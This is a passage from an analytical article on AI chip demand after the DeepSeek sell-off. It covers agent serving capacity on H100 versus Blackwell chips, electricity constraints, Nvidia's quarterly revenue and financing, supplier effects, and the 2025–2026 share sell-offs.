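| Memory left after loading the model | 40 GB | 146 GB | 3.7× |
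| Agents at once | 4 | 16 | 4× |
| Data read for each round of tokens | 76 GB | 184 GB | 2.4× |
| Time per round | 23 ms | 23 ms | 1× |
| Tokens per second, all agents | 176 | 696 | 4× |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 1,200 W | 1.7× |

Blackwell has 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed but serves four times as many agents at the same speed per agent. Epoch AI's two growth rates reflect this kind of difference. The real ratio varies with the model, the length of the text and the software.

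Performance also depends on the links between machines and on how the software stores and moves data, neither of which peak FLOP/s measures. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis points out that successive requests from an agent share most of their text. A data centre can avoid recalculating the keys and values for that text if it sends each request to the machine that already holds them, or quickly moves them to the machine handling the request. When the fast memory is full, the software has to shift some of the data to ordinary memory or disks.

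### How far electricity limits growth

In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* estimated that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice New York City's consumption. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described AI's power use as tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's.

Electricity has become scarce enough to change how people compare chips. Artificial Analysis now tests how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt without becoming too slow for its users. In the example above, Blackwell serves about 2.3 times as many agents per watt as the H100. A company that can't get more electricity could therefore serve more than twice as many agents by replacing its H100s with Blackwell chips, but it would have no power to run additional H100s.

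Over the longer run, though, AI has relied more on extra electricity than on energy-saving chips. The trends for the largest supercomputers give these times for a tenfold rise in compute:

| What happens | Growth per year | Years to 10× |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity doubles yearly and chips improve | 2.5× | 2.5 |
| Electricity doubles yearly but chips stop improving | 2× | 3.3 |
| Electricity stays fixed but chips improve | 1.25× | 10 |

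If chips stopped becoming more energy-efficient, a tenfold rise in compute would take less than a year longer. If the electricity supply stopped growing, it would take about four times as long, and developers would have to keep replacing their old chips. These figures are for ordinary compute. Agents would do better on a fixed electricity supply because newer chips help them more.

The electricity trend can't continue for long without very large new supplies. Epoch AI calculates that the leading supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, nearly as much as all AI chips needed in January 2026. So far, builders have kept finding sites. Epoch AI also finds that the record for compute in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

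### Nvidia's sales after the sell-off

Nvidia's revenue roughly tripled in seven quarters. It should have weakened if DeepSeek's methods had reduced demand for chips, as investors feared in January 2025.

| Quarter ending | Revenue ($ billion) | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 39 | |
| April 2025 | About 44 | 12% |
| July 2025 | 46.7 | 6% |
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 22% |
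| January 2026 | 68.1 | 20% |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 20% |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 18% |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 20% |

These figures are Nvidia's own. The first comes from its statement that its $68.1 billion was 73 percent more than a year before, and the second from the 6 percent rise that Nvidia (2025) reported for the following quarter. The slow quarters in the table came in the six months after the sell-off, and growth then settled at about 20 percent a quarter. Nvidia attributed $107.6 billion of the latest total to data centres.

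Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that Vera Rubin, the generation of chips after Blackwell, brought in $20 billion in the quarter when volume shipments began. That was nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia still kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, although bears had predicted that buyers would stop paying extra for the latest chips.

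Nvidia expects this to continue. It forecasts revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3 percent, for the quarter ending in January 2027, with no sales of data-centre processors to China. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), that quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise only about 4 percent, compared with the recent 20 percent a quarter. However, Nvidia usually beats its forecasts. It had forecast $108 billion for the October quarter and reported $115.8 billion.

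Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 to about 75 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). In August, the original forecast was 70 percent (Gerut, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, 2026). If the January forecast is right, 75 percent growth would bring annual revenue to about $740 billion, compared with $130 billion in the year before the DeepSeek sell-off.

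Nvidia raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, based on these forecasts. The new total would cover more than three years of production costs at the October quarter's rate, but less than two if sales grow as forecast. The commitments show that Nvidia's managers believe their own forecast, but would make a fall in demand much more expensive for the company.

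### Suppliers and competitors

Demand for Nvidia's chips also brings business to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Vera Rubin uses two of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes as well as its packaging. TSMC makes Google's TPUs too, so it earns money whichever of the two designs developers choose.

Memory makers have benefited at least as clearly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's commitments to buy memory alone exceeded its revenue for the previous quarter. Part of that sum may reflect higher prices or fear of a shortage, so it doesn't measure the number of chips, but it is hard to reconcile with falling demand.

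Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled, so the growth extends beyond Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and that Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest.

Sales across the industry therefore fit the rebound effect but don't prove it, because nobody knows how many chips developers would have bought without the efficiency gains.

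The mix of Nvidia's customers is weak evidence that lower costs brought in new users. If they did, we might expect sales to grow fastest outside the giant companies that were already buying, as happened in the year to the October quarter. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales to hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, reached $60.1 billion, an implied increase of about 70 percent, while sales to everyone else nearly tripled to $47.5 billion. But the other customers include young cloud companies that borrow heavily and AI developers that Nvidia partly finances, so their purchases may reflect easy financing as much as cheaper AI.

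The figures refute the prediction that cheap training would soon shrink the chip market. Anyone still defending it has to argue that the effect is delayed, or that sales would have grown even faster without DeepSeek's methods.

### Which savings would hurt which companies

Efficiency gains affect some chip companies more than others. The table assumes the amount of AI work stays the same, which is the worst case for sellers.

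| Change | Most exposed | Likely to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Less memory for each text | Memory makers, then Nvidia | Cloud companies short of memory |
| Less communication between chips | Makers of network equipment | Owners of chips with slow links |
| More custom chips | Nvidia | Google, Amazon, Broadcom |
| Older chips stay useful | Nvidia, TSMC, memory makers | Owners of older chips |
| Smaller training runs | Sellers of very large clusters | Smaller developers |

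Memory compression can reduce the need for processors as well as memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores a tenth as much data for a long text as V3.2. Google's TurboQuant, which drew attention in 2026, saves memory in another way, by storing the keys and values with fewer bits. In the earlier example, tenfold compression would let an H100 serve 44 agents instead of 4 at almost the same speed. Serving a fixed number of agents would then require about a tenth as many chips, and so fewer processors, because each chip comes with both a processor and memory.

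The owner could also use the saved memory to give each agent ten times as much text, which would fill the memory again. Nvidia's $160 billion of memory commitments came four months after V4's release. Compression hadn't produced a memory glut by then, though the commitments don't show how it affected demand.

Custom chips mostly move money from one chip company to another, because Google still needs manufacturing, packaging and memory for its TPUs. If Nvidia's share of newly sold compute fell from 60 to 40 percent in a year when the total grew 2.5-fold, it would still sell about 1.7 times as much compute as the year before. But it might have to cut its prices to do so, and its profits depend on a very high margin.

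### What an old chip is worth

Older chips' share of revenue and compute has fallen quickly. *The Decoder* reports, using Epoch AI's data, that the H100 brought in less than 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, while the B300, a later version of Blackwell, brought in most of it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) notes that a new flagship chip typically makes up most of the existing compute within three years of its release, mainly because buyers add so many new chips. The old ones can stay in use while their share shrinks.

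Owners have good reason to keep older chips running. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and perhaps twice that with its share of the cooling and other equipment. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 14 cents an hour. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for its H800s, and a price 90 percent lower would still cover the electricity. Staff and repairs raise the break-even price somewhat.

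When electricity is scarce, a chip's owner has to consider how much work the same power could do on newer chips. If Blackwell does 2.3 times as much agent work per watt, the electricity for an H100 earning $2 an hour could support $4.60 of work an hour. Replacing the H100 is profitable if the new hardware using that electricity costs less than the difference, $2.60 an hour. A power shortage therefore helps Nvidia sell new chips, even to customers whose old ones still work.

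Falling rental prices hurt the owners of chips first. A cloud company might borrow money to buy chips, expecting each to earn $4 an hour, and then find that customers pay only $2. Even if total AI use doubles, the company earns half the revenue it expected, because it can't rent out the same chip twice at once. Its lenders may therefore not be repaid even when AI use is rising. If the company goes bankrupt, its chips stay on the market and compete with Nvidia's new ones.

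### The bearish case in late 2026

The best reasons to worry about chipmakers now concern money more than efficient algorithms. More than half of Nvidia's revenue comes from the hyperscalers. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) put the top five's expected capital spending at nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. If even two of them cut back, Nvidia would lose a large part of its expected growth.

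In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to cover the difference, which would give lenders and shareholders a say in how many chips they buy.

Nvidia also has other customers, who provided about half of its data-centre business in August, according to Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*. But Nvidia helps to finance some of their purchases. Tunguz (2026), an investor, calculates that customers were taking 60 days to pay instead of 45, and that Nvidia held $101 billion of shares in AI startups and in cloud companies that buy its chips. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* adds that Nvidia had promised up to $105 billion of credit support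 tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio. In October, Nvidia agreed to invest $3 billion in Meta, which committed to use more of its hardware (24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta, Locking In Next-Gen Hardware Demand* (2026)).

Critics call this circular financing. Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of shares in a startup, and the startup spends the money on Nvidia's chips, which cost about $2.5 billion to make. If the startup fails, Nvidia loses only the $2.5 billion, because it got its $10 billion back when it sold the chips. The greater damage is that the $10 billion of sales looked like lasting demand but will not recur.

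The practice isn't large enough to explain the whole boom. Nvidia's revenue in the year to July 2026 was about $303 billion. Even if the companies it owned shares in had spent all $101 billion on its chips that year, two thirds of the revenue would have come from elsewhere. Nvidia's investments probably funded much less than a third of its revenue, since part of the $101 billion is likely to be a rise in the value of the shares. Credit guarantees are harder to judge, because they cost nothing until a borrower fails to pay.

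It is less clear that the buyers will earn enough. The five companies are expected to spend about $2.1 trillion in 2026 and 2027. If the equipment lasts five years, they need some $420 billion a year to recover the cost, before paying for electricity, staff or interest. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which is among the largest customers for compute, spends close to $40 billion a year, so it would take more than ten customers of its size. This overstates the problem somewhat, since buildings outlast chips and the companies use much of the equipment themselves. Anthropic's spending is also growing fourfold a year. Nvidia offers another reason for optimism, pointing to more than $2 trillion of orders that cloud companies have yet to fulfil, though that revenue depends on the customers honouring their orders.

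### Two later sell-offs

Technology shares fell again in November 2025, when investors worried that AI companies had become too expensive. Bank of Scotland's *Nvidia ‘delivered the goods and then some’ in bullish Q3 earnings* reports that Nvidia then beat expectations with revenue of $57 billion. Investors had doubted the boom just as Nvidia's revenue growth was picking up, from 6 percent in the July quarter to 22 percent in the October quarter.

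A much larger fall came a year later. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost $2.6 trillion of market value in seven weeks, more than four times what it lost on the day of the DeepSeek sell-off. *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the shares had already dropped below their October record when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive, which makes it hard to separate worries about the company's leadership from worries about AI. The shares fell further on 12 November, after the resignation (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia shares sell off as CEO Jensen Huang resigns*). On 20 November they lost 14 percent after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was examining Nvidia's accounting. Three days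 later, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang.

None of these events was a breakthrough in efficiency, and Nvidia announced its record $115.8 billion while its shares were falling. The fall is therefore poor evidence about whether AI will need fewer chips, though it does show how much investors can lose while sales are growing.

The accounting inquiry also matters here because the evidence that demand has grown relies heavily on Nvidia's reported sales. The inquiry is at an early stage, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026), and may end without any charges. Nobody has said publicly which figures the SEC is examining. Epoch AI's estimates of compute are only a partial check, since they draw on companies' financial reports. Data centres, which outsiders can see in satellite images, and Broadcom's shipments, which don't depend on Nvidia's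 accounts, are better evidence, and both have grown quickly. Even a serious correction to Nvidia's revenue would probably not show that demand for AI chips has fallen since January 2025.
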